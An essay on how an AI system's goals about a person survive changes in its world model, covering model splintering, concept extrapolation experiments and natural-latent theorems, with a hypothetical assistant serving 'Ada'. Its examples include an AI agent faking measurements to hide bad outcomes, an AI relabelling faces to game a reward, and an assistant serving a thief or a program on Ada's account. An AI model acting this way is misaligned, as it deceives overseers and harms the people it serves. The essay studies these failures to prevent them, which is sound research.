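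*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that Bayesian updating requires an agent that starts out large enough to model many ways the world might be. A real agent is smaller than the world, so it will sometimes have to add possibilities that it could not represent before.

Some agents already do this. In the games that *OPINE-World* plays, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so if one type of object seems to respond in two different ways, the agent concludes that its categories are missing a distinction and looks for one that separates the cases. When it earns a reward or revises its idea of the goal, it restates the goal as yes-or-no requirements on the objects it currently recognizes. With this system, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 of 25 games, and its score for efficiency relative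 to human players rose from 1.5% to 78.4%. So it is practical and useful for an agent to change its ontology in the middle of a task. But these agents are trying to discover a goal that the game already has, and if they restate it wrongly, they can find out by carrying out their plan and getting no reward, whereas Ada's household has no score that would reveal such a mistake.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* suggests a different way to avoid translation, in which the agent assigns value directly to propositions at any level of description, such as "Ada got the help she asked for", rather than to complete states of the world. Tables and chairs would have the same standing as quarks, and a new theory of quarks would not change what the goal is about. A reviewer of the post replied that this is at best a hint of a solution, because it doesn't explain what language the propositions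 are in or how observations should change their value. The difficulty would also move from the goal to the agent's beliefs. An agent that models the world as fields would still need the probability that Ada got her help given a particular pattern of fields, and that probability does the same job as $\phi$.

### When should a translation exist?

The search returns the best map it finds, even if no good one exists. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Rao Pärnpuu's Tartu thesis, helps tell these cases apart by dividing changes in a model's level of detail into three kinds, ordered by difficulty.

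The easiest case is *reduction*, where a "bridge law" connects a category in one model to one in the other. The thesis gives the molecular theory of heat as an example. A sharp $\phi$ should exist here, and the agent may not have to search for it. One reader of de Blanc's paper pointed out that the evidence for a new model usually also shows how it relates to the old one. An assistant that learned about cells by studying human bodies, including Ada's, would know which cells were hers.

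The second kind is *multiple realizability*, where many different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level thing. Two people can both be in pain although their brains are doing different things. Pärnpuu concludes that simple bridge laws fail here, and that observing behaviour helps with some traits, such as eye colour, but can mislead about mental states. This is less of an obstacle for scoring than it sounds, because $\phi$ maps new states to old ones, and it can map many brain states to the single old state "Ada is in pain". It is harder to know which brain states should map to that old state, especially if some have never occurred.

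Multiple realizability also makes the quality of the fit hard to interpret. If a thousand equally likely new states correspond to one old state, then $\phi^{-1}$ can give the correct one a probability of only 1 in 1,000. This adds about 10 bits to the divergence each time the new model is certain which state comes next, even if $\phi$ is perfect. Engineers therefore can't treat a large divergence as a warning that the translation is wrong.

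The hardest kind is *incommensurability*, a term from the philosophy of science for theories whose concepts have no logical connection. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories both explain the motion of the planets but share only the observations. Incommensurability occurs in a replacement, and Pärnpuu concludes that the agent would need some understanding of the theories themselves.

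The corridor method has an advantage here because it uses only shared observations and actions. It could probably translate a goal about where a planet appears in the sky. A goal about mass would be harder. Relativity has one quantity that grows with an object's speed and another that doesn't, and at low speeds both agree with Newton's mass. "Mass" then has the same problem as "third position". The natural latents theorem gives conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another model, but de Blanc's method doesn't check any such conditions.

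Sometimes a goal should not be translated. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval machine that kills witches because, in its model, they cause disease. Pärnpuu can't see what would justify moving from witches to bacteria. A method that matches states by their effects could still match witches to infected people, since witches make people ill in the old model and infected people do in the new one. The machine might then start killing the sick. The third requirement assumes that both models resemble reality, but the old model here does not.

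Ada is real, but the assistant's first model of her may be mistaken in a similar way. If it represented her mainly as the source of authorized instructions, the best match in the new model would be whatever now issues them, which could be a program running on her account. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai hopes for a general algorithm that could take an agent from any ontology to any other, but allows that human world models may be too much of an evolved hodgepodge for any principled translation to exist.

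## What happens to a goal about a person when the AI's model becomes more detailed?

De Blanc's method searches for a translation between two models. But even the correct translation can leave the goal ambiguous, because a more detailed model usually describes situations that the old one could not represent. Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering* in *Generalised models*. A concept becomes ambiguous when a better model separates features that used to go together. Armstrong began this work in 2020 and later co-founded a company, Aligned AI, which has run experiments on the problem.

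### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong treats a model as three things, $M = (F, E, Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, such as the temperature of a room or whether a face is visible. $E$ is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values the model is meant to cover. $Q$ gives the probability of some environments given others, written $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$. In a simple model of a gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount, $E$ is the range of everyday conditions, and $Q$ is the ideal gas law, which predicts any one of the four features from the other three.

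The definition is deliberately loose, to cover both AIXI and Newtonian mechanics. Armstrong wants to study the step from one imperfect model to the next, which he thinks researchers neglect when they measure everything against an ideal reasoner. AIXI can go from classical to quantum physics without trouble, but it does so by reweighting its programs, as it does after every observation, so the algorithm doesn't mark this change as a good time to check the goal.

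A new model $M^* = (F^*, E^*, Q^*)$ is a refinement of $M$ if it covers everything the old model did and is at least as good by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. "Covers" means that a map $q$ takes the environments in some part $E^*_0$ of $E^*$ to old environments, and leaves no old environment out. For the gas, the new model might add the size of the molecules, and $q$ forgets it again. To compare the predictions, Armstrong translates the new ones back into old terms:

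$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

This definition doesn't require the new model to keep the old features, so it also includes some replacements, as long as someone can supply $q$. Armstrong assumes that $q$ exists and offers no way to find it.

Now let $R$ be a reward function, a rule that scores the old environments. A *refactoring* of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ for the new model that agrees with the old scores wherever $q$ applies:

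$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0$$

The equation imposes no constraint outside $E^*_0$, so two refactorings that match on everything the old model covered can still differ completely on the rest.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong illustrates this with Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a factory that sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. Suppose the first reward function counts red objects, and a refinement then adds shape and glow to the model. The new reward could count cubes, or smooth objects, or any weighted mixture of the four rube features whose weights sum to 1. Every rube has all four and every blegg has none, so all these rewards give the same count, and the added detail causes no splintering.

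Then suppose one red cube with fur turns up among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. That single object is enough to make the goal ambiguous, because a reward that counts red objects includes it and a reward that counts smooth objects does not.

### Scoring Ada and the thief

Ada's assistant recognises her by her face, voice, login and body. Let each feature be 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the assistant score how far a situation counts as Ada giving an instruction:

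$$R^* = w_{\text{face}}\,x_{\text{face}} + w_{\text{voice}}\,x_{\text{voice}} + w_{\text{login}}\,x_{\text{login}} + w_{\text{body}}\,x_{\text{body}}, \qquad \text{weights summing to } 1$$

As long as the features always occur together, all four are 1 or all four are 0, so the score is 1 or 0 whatever the weights are. Other situations give different results:

| Situation | Features present | Body only | Equal weights | Voice only |
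|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada at her desk | all four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty room | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloned voice with stolen login | voice, login | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ada asleep on the sofa | face, body | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ada calling from a friend's phone | voice | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The assistant's data contains only the situations in the first two rows. With equal weights, the thief scores twice as high as Ada on the phone. The thief scores higher with any positive weights, because the thief has every feature that the phone call has and a login as well.

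The weights can also be negative. Armstrong describes a reward that gives redness a negative weight but still identifies every rube in training, because the other features outweigh it. In Ada's case, the weights could be 1 for her face, 0.5 each for her voice and body, and −1 for her login. She scores 1 at her desk. The thief scores −0.5, but Ada scores even lower, −1, when she logs in silently from a hotel.

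The trouble comes from situations that separate the seven features, not from the number of features in the model. The assistant could go on to learn Ada's gait, fingerprints and blood type, and all the weightings would still agree as long as the seven features stayed together.

The thief may do better before the model improves. Suppose the camera and microphone are off and the thief sends a message from Ada's account. The assistant can't observe the other three features, but its old $Q$ treats them as certain given the login. Every version of the goal therefore gives the message a full score, so the goal doesn't splinter and the thief gets whatever he asks for. If the assistant then learns that 2% of such messages come from someone else, the expected score falls to 0.98 under a body-only goal but stays at 1 under a login-only goal. The better model reveals an ambiguity that the goal already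 had. Engineers can use this difference as a warning, and the assistant could ask Ada or act cautiously.

Sometimes the AI itself becomes able to separate the features. AXRP's *18* (2022), a podcast interview with Armstrong, discusses an AI that learns from pictures in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it. If the AI can later change the text, it can produce a frowning face marked "happy". Similarly, an assistant that learns to synthesize speech can produce Ada's voice without Ada speaking.

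People can also keep features together. Armstrong observes that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear, and that this would be harder if Neanderthals still existed. He mentions the option of not creating such borderline cases. Ada can decide not to set up a program that answers her calls in her voice, though she can't prevent a thief from cloning it.

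### How small updates can hide a splintering

Comparing each version of a model only with the one before it can miss an ambiguity in the goal. Suppose the assistant's first model tracks only logins, in a household where Ada alone uses her account. Its developers then release it into offices and onto phones, where people share passwords. The model still tracks only logins, so the obvious way to extend its goal is to keep counting them. By the time a later update adds faces, the goal is plainly about logins, and the obvious extension is the same. Neither step looks ambiguous, even though the original goal could have been about either Ada or her logins.

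Comparing the final model directly with the original household gives a different result, because the login and the face always went together in the household, so the training supports a goal about either one. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against a model of the training environment rather than against the latest version. For Ada's assistant, the developers would have to keep their original data and rerun the comparison after every update, even if the last twenty updates passed.

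### Why the definition depends on "natural"

Under Armstrong's definition, a refinement splinters a reward unless the reward has exactly one *natural* refactoring in the new model. A natural refactoring roughly matches the old scores and is simple to define using the new features. A goal therefore splinters if it has several plausible successors, such as the body-only and voice-only versions above, or if it has none, as could happen to a goal about Ada in a model that contains only fields.

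Without the word "natural", every update would splinter every goal. Suppose the extra object in the factory is an ordinary rube. A reward that counts red objects *except that one* still fits all the old data. This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", which he defined as, roughly, green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Similarly, "serve Ada until 2030 and her sister Bea after that" fits everything the assistant has observed.

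In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan pressed Armstrong on this point. He noted that the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin transactions, gets longer almost every day, so the world is always in a new state. Data suggesting that someone wants a high bank balance is also consistent with them wanting a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but said the set of acceptable ways to extend a goal doesn't grow with the set of possible ways. If nothing relevant has changed, he argued, the AI should ignore the possibility of a sudden reversal, as scientists do. A person who really intended to reverse course would leave some evidence, such as plans to cash out.

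That is a reasonable policy, but it requires a standard of simplicity, which depends on the features a model starts with. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" is the complicated concept. Armstrong notes that different rules can look simple depending on whether a model records temperature or how far the temperature is from normal. For Ada, a preference for simplicity could favor the wrong rule. A living woman is a vague region in a model of cells, while a login is a short string that either matches or doesn't, so "serve the account holder" may well be the simplest rule available.

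An odd-looking exception can also be correct. One reader of Armstrong's work imagined that the factory manager keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. A good sorting robot should leave those two alone, even though this requires a special clause in its rule. Similarly, Ada might sign a power of attorney that puts Bea in charge if Ada loses the capacity to decide for herself. "Serve Ada until she loses capacity, then Bea" has the same form as the rule about 2030, but there is evidence for this switch. Armstrong's policy would handle this case correctly, provided the assistant counts the document as evidence about whom to serve.

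Armstrong admits that terms like "simply" are vague, and suggests measuring degrees of splintering instead of giving a yes or no. The choice of measure also matters. If the thief appears on one day in 10,000 and Ada's features occur together on all the others, the average scores of the body-only and voice-only goals differ by only 0.0001. In a test based on averages, the two goals would look the same, even though one day is long enough for the thief to empty a bank account.

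He later restated the formalism in category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. He told AXRP that it may be too general to be useful except as an aid to thinking. One can easily construct toy worlds where a concept extends smoothly and others where it can't extend safely at all, and he thinks only experiments can show which case human values resemble.

### Rewarding what is familiar

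A reward learned from examples doesn't depend on anything that was the same in all of them. If an AI learns to tell happy humans from sad ones, none of its examples are robots, so being human makes no difference to the score. The AI could then replace people with cheerful humanoid robots. Ada's assistant would have the same problem if its training compared only a satisfied Ada with a dissatisfied one.

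Armstrong proposes a *feature-preserving* reward, which also favours environments that resemble the training data. The extra term is $\log Q(e)$, where $Q(e)$ is the probability that the original model gives to the environment $e$. It is close to zero for common situations and very negative for rare ones. His main formula multiplies it by the gap between $R$ and the highest possible score, which has an odd result, because a robot with the top score then escapes the penalty. Simply adding the term works better:

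$$R(e) + \alpha \log Q(e)$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and natural logarithms, an evening in which Ada is satisfied, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, scores about 0.65. A robot Ada with a probability of 1 in a trillion scores about −0.38, so the assistant has no reason to build one. The same idea helps when someone wishes for a genie to get their mother out of a burning house. In examples of her outside the house, she is also alive, so the reward would favour rescuing her over merely removing her body.

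Armstrong says this reward is almost certainly too strict to use. If the date is one of the features and training ended in 2026, every situation in 2027 has probability zero, and the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity. He suggests setting a floor. But if the floor applies to the whole environment, every situation in 2027 gets the same penalty, so the reward no longer distinguishes Ada from the robot.

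Removing the date doesn't help for long, because Ada also turns 43, goes grey and moves house. The assistant chooses its actions by their expected score, so it would have a reason to prevent these changes. It might discourage her from taking a job abroad, even if the job would be good for her, because its model contains no Ada who lives abroad.

Designers could loosen the reward in two ways. They could add more examples, including robots with a low score, so that the difference between a person and a robot affects the reward directly. They could also list features that may change without penalty. Armstrong gives the example of a medical AI trained only on healthy people, in whom working digestion and an active brain occur together. Its designers could allow the two to vary separately and tell the AI to care about the brain. For Ada, the features allowed to change might include her age, address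 and hair. Armstrong warns that every added freedom creates new ways to go wrong. If her voice may change with age, for example, an imperfect clone of it becomes more acceptable. The designers would also need to know which changes Ada can go through and still be the person they meant, which the original goal didn't specify.

### Are unfamiliar inputs a different problem?

Another reader objected that Armstrong's account combines two separate problems. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, and ends up sorting them by colour. It will misclassify a white cat, even though its features and probabilities haven't changed. On this view, the mistake comes from an unfamiliar input, whereas splintering happens when a learning system revises its own features.

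Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since methods for one problem may well work for the other. The reader answered that it matters for prevention, because developers can control or monitor the environment in one case and change how the system learns in the other. Both agreed that the remedies may be much the same once something has gone wrong, though Armstrong was most interested in what the AI could do by itself without being switched off. In the later interview he placed both problems on a continuum, with a car in a new colour at one end and a change of ontology at the other.

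The formalism supports Armstrong, because it counts a wider set of environments with the same features as a refinement. But someone has to make the comparison, and a classifier that keeps sorting animals by colour won't. The reader is also right about prevention. Stronger passwords protect Ada's assistant against thieves, and developers can test it by hiring actors to stage impersonations. Neither measure helps if a software update changes what the assistant's internal code for "Ada" stands for.

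### Experiments on concept extrapolation

*Concept extrapolation* is Armstrong's term for extending a concept safely past a splintering. The experiments so far use pictures, text and a video game. An early benchmark from Aligned AI uses the happy and sad faces. In the labelled pictures, the text always matches the expression. The algorithm also gets unlabelled pictures, in some of which the two don't match, and has to produce one classifier for the text and another for the expression. Two copies of a perfect text classifier would score 75% on average, because one would be right about every text and the other about half the expressions. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% when only 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatches.

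The unlabelled pictures also limit the ways of splitting a concept that a system has to consider, because it only needs those that appear in its data. Armstrong described an even simpler task on AXRP, in which each image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, but any curve of any digit would also tell the images apart. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the top digit and the bottom one. If they mix left and right halves of digits, a different distinction is useful.

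The game was CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so standard agents learned to go right and ignore the coin. Aligned AI's agent explored levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward there, and identified two goals compatible with its training. Fortune (2023) reported that the agent needed 50 examples with the coin in different places to learn the correct goal, and that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many.

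Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published the method in detail. ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It trains several classifiers at once, and all of them have to get the labelled data right. On the unlabelled data, it finds the examples where they already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. The user sets a lower limit $\bar r$ on the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled examples on which the concepts really differ. With $N$ unlabelled examples and $K$ classifiers that answer yes or no, there are $2^K - 2$ ways to disagree, and by default ACE picks about

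$$k = \frac{N\,\bar r}{2^K - 2}$$

examples for each of them. For 1,000 examples, a limit of 10% and two classifiers, $k$ is 50. With one classifier for each of Ada's four features, there would be 14 ways to disagree, which are the 14 combinations that her assistant has never encountered, and only 7 examples for each. The experiments used two classifiers throughout.

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with two similar methods, DivDis and D-BAT, on six datasets where two concepts matched perfectly in the labelled data. In one, all the women were blond and all the men dark-haired. They varied the true mix rate from 10% to 100%. With its limit at 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was also 10%. With the limit at 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% or more but poorly below that, because it forced the classifiers to disagree about examples on which the concepts agreed.

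Another test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. Here the labelled data included a few pictures in which the bird and background did not match. The table gives percentages of correct answers, and "worst group" is the combination of bird and background on which a method did worst at recognising the bird.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
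|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, limit 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, limit 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

At least for the worst group, the large gain over standard training almost disappears if the limit is wrong. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to choose the limit from unlabelled data, but they describe it as somewhat ad hoc.

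The test closest to Ada's situation involved tampering. A system learned from measurements that were always accurate in easy cases, but in harder cases an AI agent might have faked them to hide a bad outcome. About 10% of the hard cases were fakes. ACE had to tell real successes from fake ones without using any measurements from the hard cases. On a standard measure of how well a method ranks real successes above fakes, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one of the two datasets. On the other, it clearly beat simple baselines but not the best method. An assistant that could do this for Ada might notice that her camera was playing a recording.

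These are good results on a problem that standard training handles badly, but Ada's case is harder. The lowest mix rate in the main comparison was 10%, whereas impersonations of Ada might make up 0.01% of the assistant's observations. ACE would need a limit below 0.01%, and 10,000 unlabelled examples would contain about one impersonation. ACE also produces only candidate classifiers, so someone still has to choose between them using a few correct labels. In the comparison across six datasets, the researchers used the true test labels to match classifiers to concepts. Daniels and colleagues add that classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case it's possible that none of them has learned the intended concept.

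Armstrong has since moved from classifiers to a broader programme. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026) sets out a plan for a small team to work on three abilities: recognising when a situation goes beyond what an AI's values cover, selecting the concepts that matter there, and extending the values to it. The planned outputs include new benchmarks and demonstrations on toy problems.

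To illustrate what current systems lack, Armstrong adapted the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. His prompt to Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable described a man who grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says that this fellow, who is small, pale and a bit stupid, isn't human. The model answered that the fellow was human, even though it recognised the story and said the man should have used a plucked bird. Armstrong concedes that the prompt was misleading, and another commenter pointed out that the model had only a few words of description, whereas anyone in the room would have seen a chicken. But Ada's assistant will also get much of its information about her from text that other people write. If a relative describes her as a confused old woman who keeps interfering with the account, the assistant may not identify the woman as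 Ada.

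## When is a concept guaranteed to exist in another model, and is a person such a concept?

De Blanc searches for a map between two world models, and Armstrong assumes that someone can supply one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that part of this map must exist for some concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variables determine hers, whichever ones Bob uses. For Ada's assistant, Alice is the assistant before a change of model and Bob is the assistant afterwards.

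Alice can be sure her concept exists in another model if the concept is a *natural latent*, a latent variable that explains all the dependence between several observations and can be read off from each of them alone. Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any small region gives almost the same temperature reading. Collisions between molecules have erased every other connection between regions that are far apart. So anyone whose model explains why two such regions resemble each other has the information needed to work out the temperature, even if they have no concept of heat.

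### The conditions and the theorems

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations. A latent variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between them if they are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, the bias of a coin mediates between two flips. The *mediation error* $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that one observation still gives about the other when $\Lambda$ is known.

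*Redundancy* means that each observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, $\Lambda$ is the colour of a bike, and any small patch of a photo of the frame would show it. The *redundancy error* $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the larger of the uncertainties $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$ that remain about $\Lambda$ after seeing only one observation $X_j$. Both errors are measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

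Now suppose the old model's latent $\Lambda_{\text{old}}$ is redundant and the new model's latent $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ mediates. Then $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ determines $\Lambda_{\text{old}}$. Redundancy means that something calculated from $X_1$ always equals something calculated from $X_2$. But once $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and independent quantities can't always agree unless they are constant. So each value of $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ allows only one value of $\Lambda_{\text{old}}$. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains is at most

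$$H(\Lambda_{\text{old}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell's other theorem shows that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the observations and both of their latents mediate. Then Alice is guaranteed that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part follows from the previous result. For the "only if" part, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so her latent has to be a function of $X_2$ too, which satisfies the redundancy condition.

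The new model might retain only a recording of one of two meetings with Ada. If that recording isn't enough to determine who she is, the new model doesn't represent her.

### Does "which person is this?" qualify?

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss persons, so the figures here are only an illustration of their bound. Suppose the person in the house is equally likely to be Ada or her sister Bea. The assistant gets two observations, each of which indicates the right sister 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Identity then mediates exactly, and so does any new latent that explains the observations completely, which makes $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ zero. The redundancy error is

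$$-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

so at most 0.16 of the original 1 bit remains uncertain. When a question has two possible answers and $b$ bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most $b/2$ of the time, which is 8% here.

| Each observation | Redundancy error (bits) | Bound (bits) | Best guess wrong at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% reliable | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1% |
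| 99% reliable | 0.081 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 90% reliable | 0.469 | 0.94 | 47% |
| Five glimpses, each 90% reliable | 0.043 | 0.09 | 4% |

At 90% reliability the guarantee is almost worthless, since tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. The last row groups many weak observations into two large ones, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for dice. Five glimpses of Ada in the morning and five in the evening give a stronger guarantee than a single 99% reliable sighting at each time. But this works only if the glimpses go wrong independently. If Bea wears Ada's coat all morning, all five morning glimpses could be wrong.

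These figures also assume that both sisters are equally common. If an impostor appears in one of every 10,000 observations, the total uncertainty about identity is only 0.0015 bits. A new model that ignored impostors would satisfy any bound looser than that. Like Armstrong's average scores, the bound is least informative about rare cases, which may include a theft.

The exact version of the theorem would hardly ever apply to a person. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of a fair bit and a copy that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random bit. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything that two observers, who see one bit each, can both work out with certainty. The same would be true of a face at the door and a voice on the phone. If there is any chance, however small, that Ada's voice accompanies Bea's face,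 then any quantity that the face and the voice each determine with certainty must have the same value for Ada's face and Bea's.

The smallest achievable error is larger for some concepts than for others. The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out the best possible trade-off between the two errors when both observations are noisy measurements that follow a bell curve. It measures redundancy error as the information one observation adds about the concept after you have seen the other. If the concept has to explain all the agreement between the observations, this error approaches half a bit as they become more alike, but falls to zero only if they are identical. Two long runs of rolls of the same biased die show a similar effect. However long the runs are, adding the second doubles the data, which gives about half a bit more precision about the bias.

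Identity has separate values, like the sides of a coin, so the error in the table keeps shrinking as the sensors improve. How tired Ada is, or how much she wants to move house, varies by degree, so the half-bit error could persist however good the sensors are. The reference to Ada in a goal may therefore translate more precisely than the measurements of her wishes that the goal also needs. It is unclear how much this matters, because half a bit of error in the last decimal place of someone's tiredness makes no practical difference.

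Some concepts are fuzzy, meaning that the observations narrow them down without fixing them. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a good fuzzy natural latent always implies a sharp one. If the fuzzy concept's errors add up to $e$, there is a sharp concept, computed from the observations, whose errors add up to at most $Ce$, where $C$ is a constant. A 2025 attempt had produced $C = 9$ but contained a fatal flaw. The new proof gave $C = 1771$, and within weeks commenters used AI to lower it to 96. With 1771, the theorem is useless for a yes-or-no question unless the fuzzy errors are extremely small. With 96, a total error of a thousandth of a bit guarantees a sharp concept with a total error below a tenth of a bit. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is about 2.

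### An exact copy of Ada

Now suppose that instead of Bea there is an exact copy of Ada, with the same face, voice and memories. No observation indicates which of the two is present, so the redundancy error is 1 bit and the bound is 2 bits. Since there is only 1 bit to know, the guarantee no longer holds. A new model could have a single element meaning "someone exactly like Ada is here". This would explain every resemblance between sightings and predict as well as before, but it would contain no information about which of the two was the original. Better sensors could distinguish Ada from an identical twin, but they can't help with an exact copy unless the AI has kept track of which body was where.

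Real copies would soon stop being exact. If one spends Monday in Leeds and the other stays at home, a short conversation about Monday will distinguish them, and so will many later conversations. The answer to "Which of them went to Leeds?" should then stay the same when the model changes. But that answer doesn't settle whom the assistant should serve, because both women continue the life that the old model represented with one element, and the designers never said which continuation they meant.

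Even without a copy, the result depends on what counts as an observation. Apart from red blood cells, nearly every cell in Ada's body contains her genome, so the genome is easy to recover from small samples of her. If the new model describes people as cells, the genome is the obvious concept to look for. But an identical twin would have the same genome, and so does a tube of Ada's blood. Someone who compared sightings of Ada would instead arrive at her face, her voice and the way she talks. The theorem can apply to both concepts, and it doesn't favour the one the designers had in mind. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents already agree on how to divide the world into observations.

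### Mood, clothes and slow changes

Two sightings of Ada on the same morning share her mood and clothes as well as her identity. Suppose she is equally likely to be cheerful or irritable, and her mood is obvious each time. The sightings are not independent even given that both are of Ada, because her mood at breakfast predicts her mood an hour later. Her mood contributes one bit of mediation error, and her clothes add more. Identity alone is therefore not a natural latent over these sightings by Wentworth and Lorell's definition.

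For $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ to determine $\Lambda_{\text{old}}$, the new latent has to mediate, but the old one only has to be redundant. A person's identity can be read off from each sighting of her, so any new latent that explains the resemblance between sightings, including resemblance in mood and clothes, must also determine who she is. Wentworth and Lorell's worked example has this structure. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. This majority side doesn't explain the flips, since a coin can favour heads slightly or strongly, but it is usually the same in both batches, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The bias does explain the flips, so it determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

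To do what Ada wants, the assistant has to know her wishes as well as who she is, and a wish is more like a mood than an identity. If she says over breakfast, in a message and again on the phone that she wants to cancel a trip, any one of the three is enough to recover the wish, so a good new model has to contain it. If she mentions it only once and nothing else reveals it, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new model will contain it.

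Comparing observations that are further apart in time can yield a fully natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems with *timescale separation*, where after a certain time one part of the state is almost certainly unchanged and the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is then a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. After a month, Ada's mood and clothes from the first sighting no longer help predict the second, but her face, voice and memories of childhood are still there.

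People don't divide neatly into a permanent part and a changing part. Ada's mood lasts for hours, her haircut for weeks, her job for years and her face for decades. Whatever interval we choose, something about her will be halfway through changing. An interval long enough for her job and tastes to change completely may also be long enough for her voice to become hard to recognise. Her current state, including everything that changes slowly, would explain the connection between her past and her future, but the assistant can't learn all of that state from one sighting.

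Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* fits this better because it allows many latent variables, each contributing to some of the observations. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk who gets several questions at once has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The best system keeps that pile small, so information that several answers share goes in its own notebook. For Ada, a notebook about who she is would be tagged for every sighting. Another would cover her mood on Tuesday, and a third her clothes that day, with tags for the camera but not for phone calls.

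*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations. In a perfect condensation, any single observation is enough to recover every latent that contributes to it. Two perfect condensations of the same data need not match latent by latent, but a latent and all the latents of wider scope above it in one model together determine the corresponding group in the other. "Ada, in Tuesday's mood" would therefore translate as a unit, even if the new model separated her character from her mood differently. When a condensation is imperfect, some of the information about a concept may end up in neighbouring concepts, so part of the old model's information about Ada could appear in the new model's account of her household.

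Eisenstat's theory has its own difficulty with gradual change. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a tree, where one latent describes the whole tree and others describe its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, we can skip a branch and still recover the tree's shape. If their sizes are closer, the tree's latent becomes hard to separate from a branch's. Another example is a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down one step at a time. Two models may divide the same walk at different points, so their variables don't match one to one, but each variable in one model is almost determined by a few in the other.

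Two models might divide Ada's life differently, one at 18 and 40 and the other at 25 and 60. A goal about Ada at every age would carry over from the first model to the second, because it covers all the pieces. But a goal about "Ada as she is now" would correspond to parts of several pieces in the second model, and someone would have to decide which parts to include.

### What if the new model predicts better?

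The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the observations in question. They do after a re-encoding, so the theorem applies however complicated the new code is, as long as the new latents mediate. This is useful because re-encodings will probably be the most frequent changes.

But an AI usually adopts a new model because it predicts better. The guarantee still holds if the improvement doesn't affect predictions about the observations that the concept connects, since the agents need to agree only about those. An assistant that gets better at forecasting the weather can keep its predictions about Ada's face and voice. If it discovers that Ada has a twin, or that someone else often uses her account, its predictions about Ada change.

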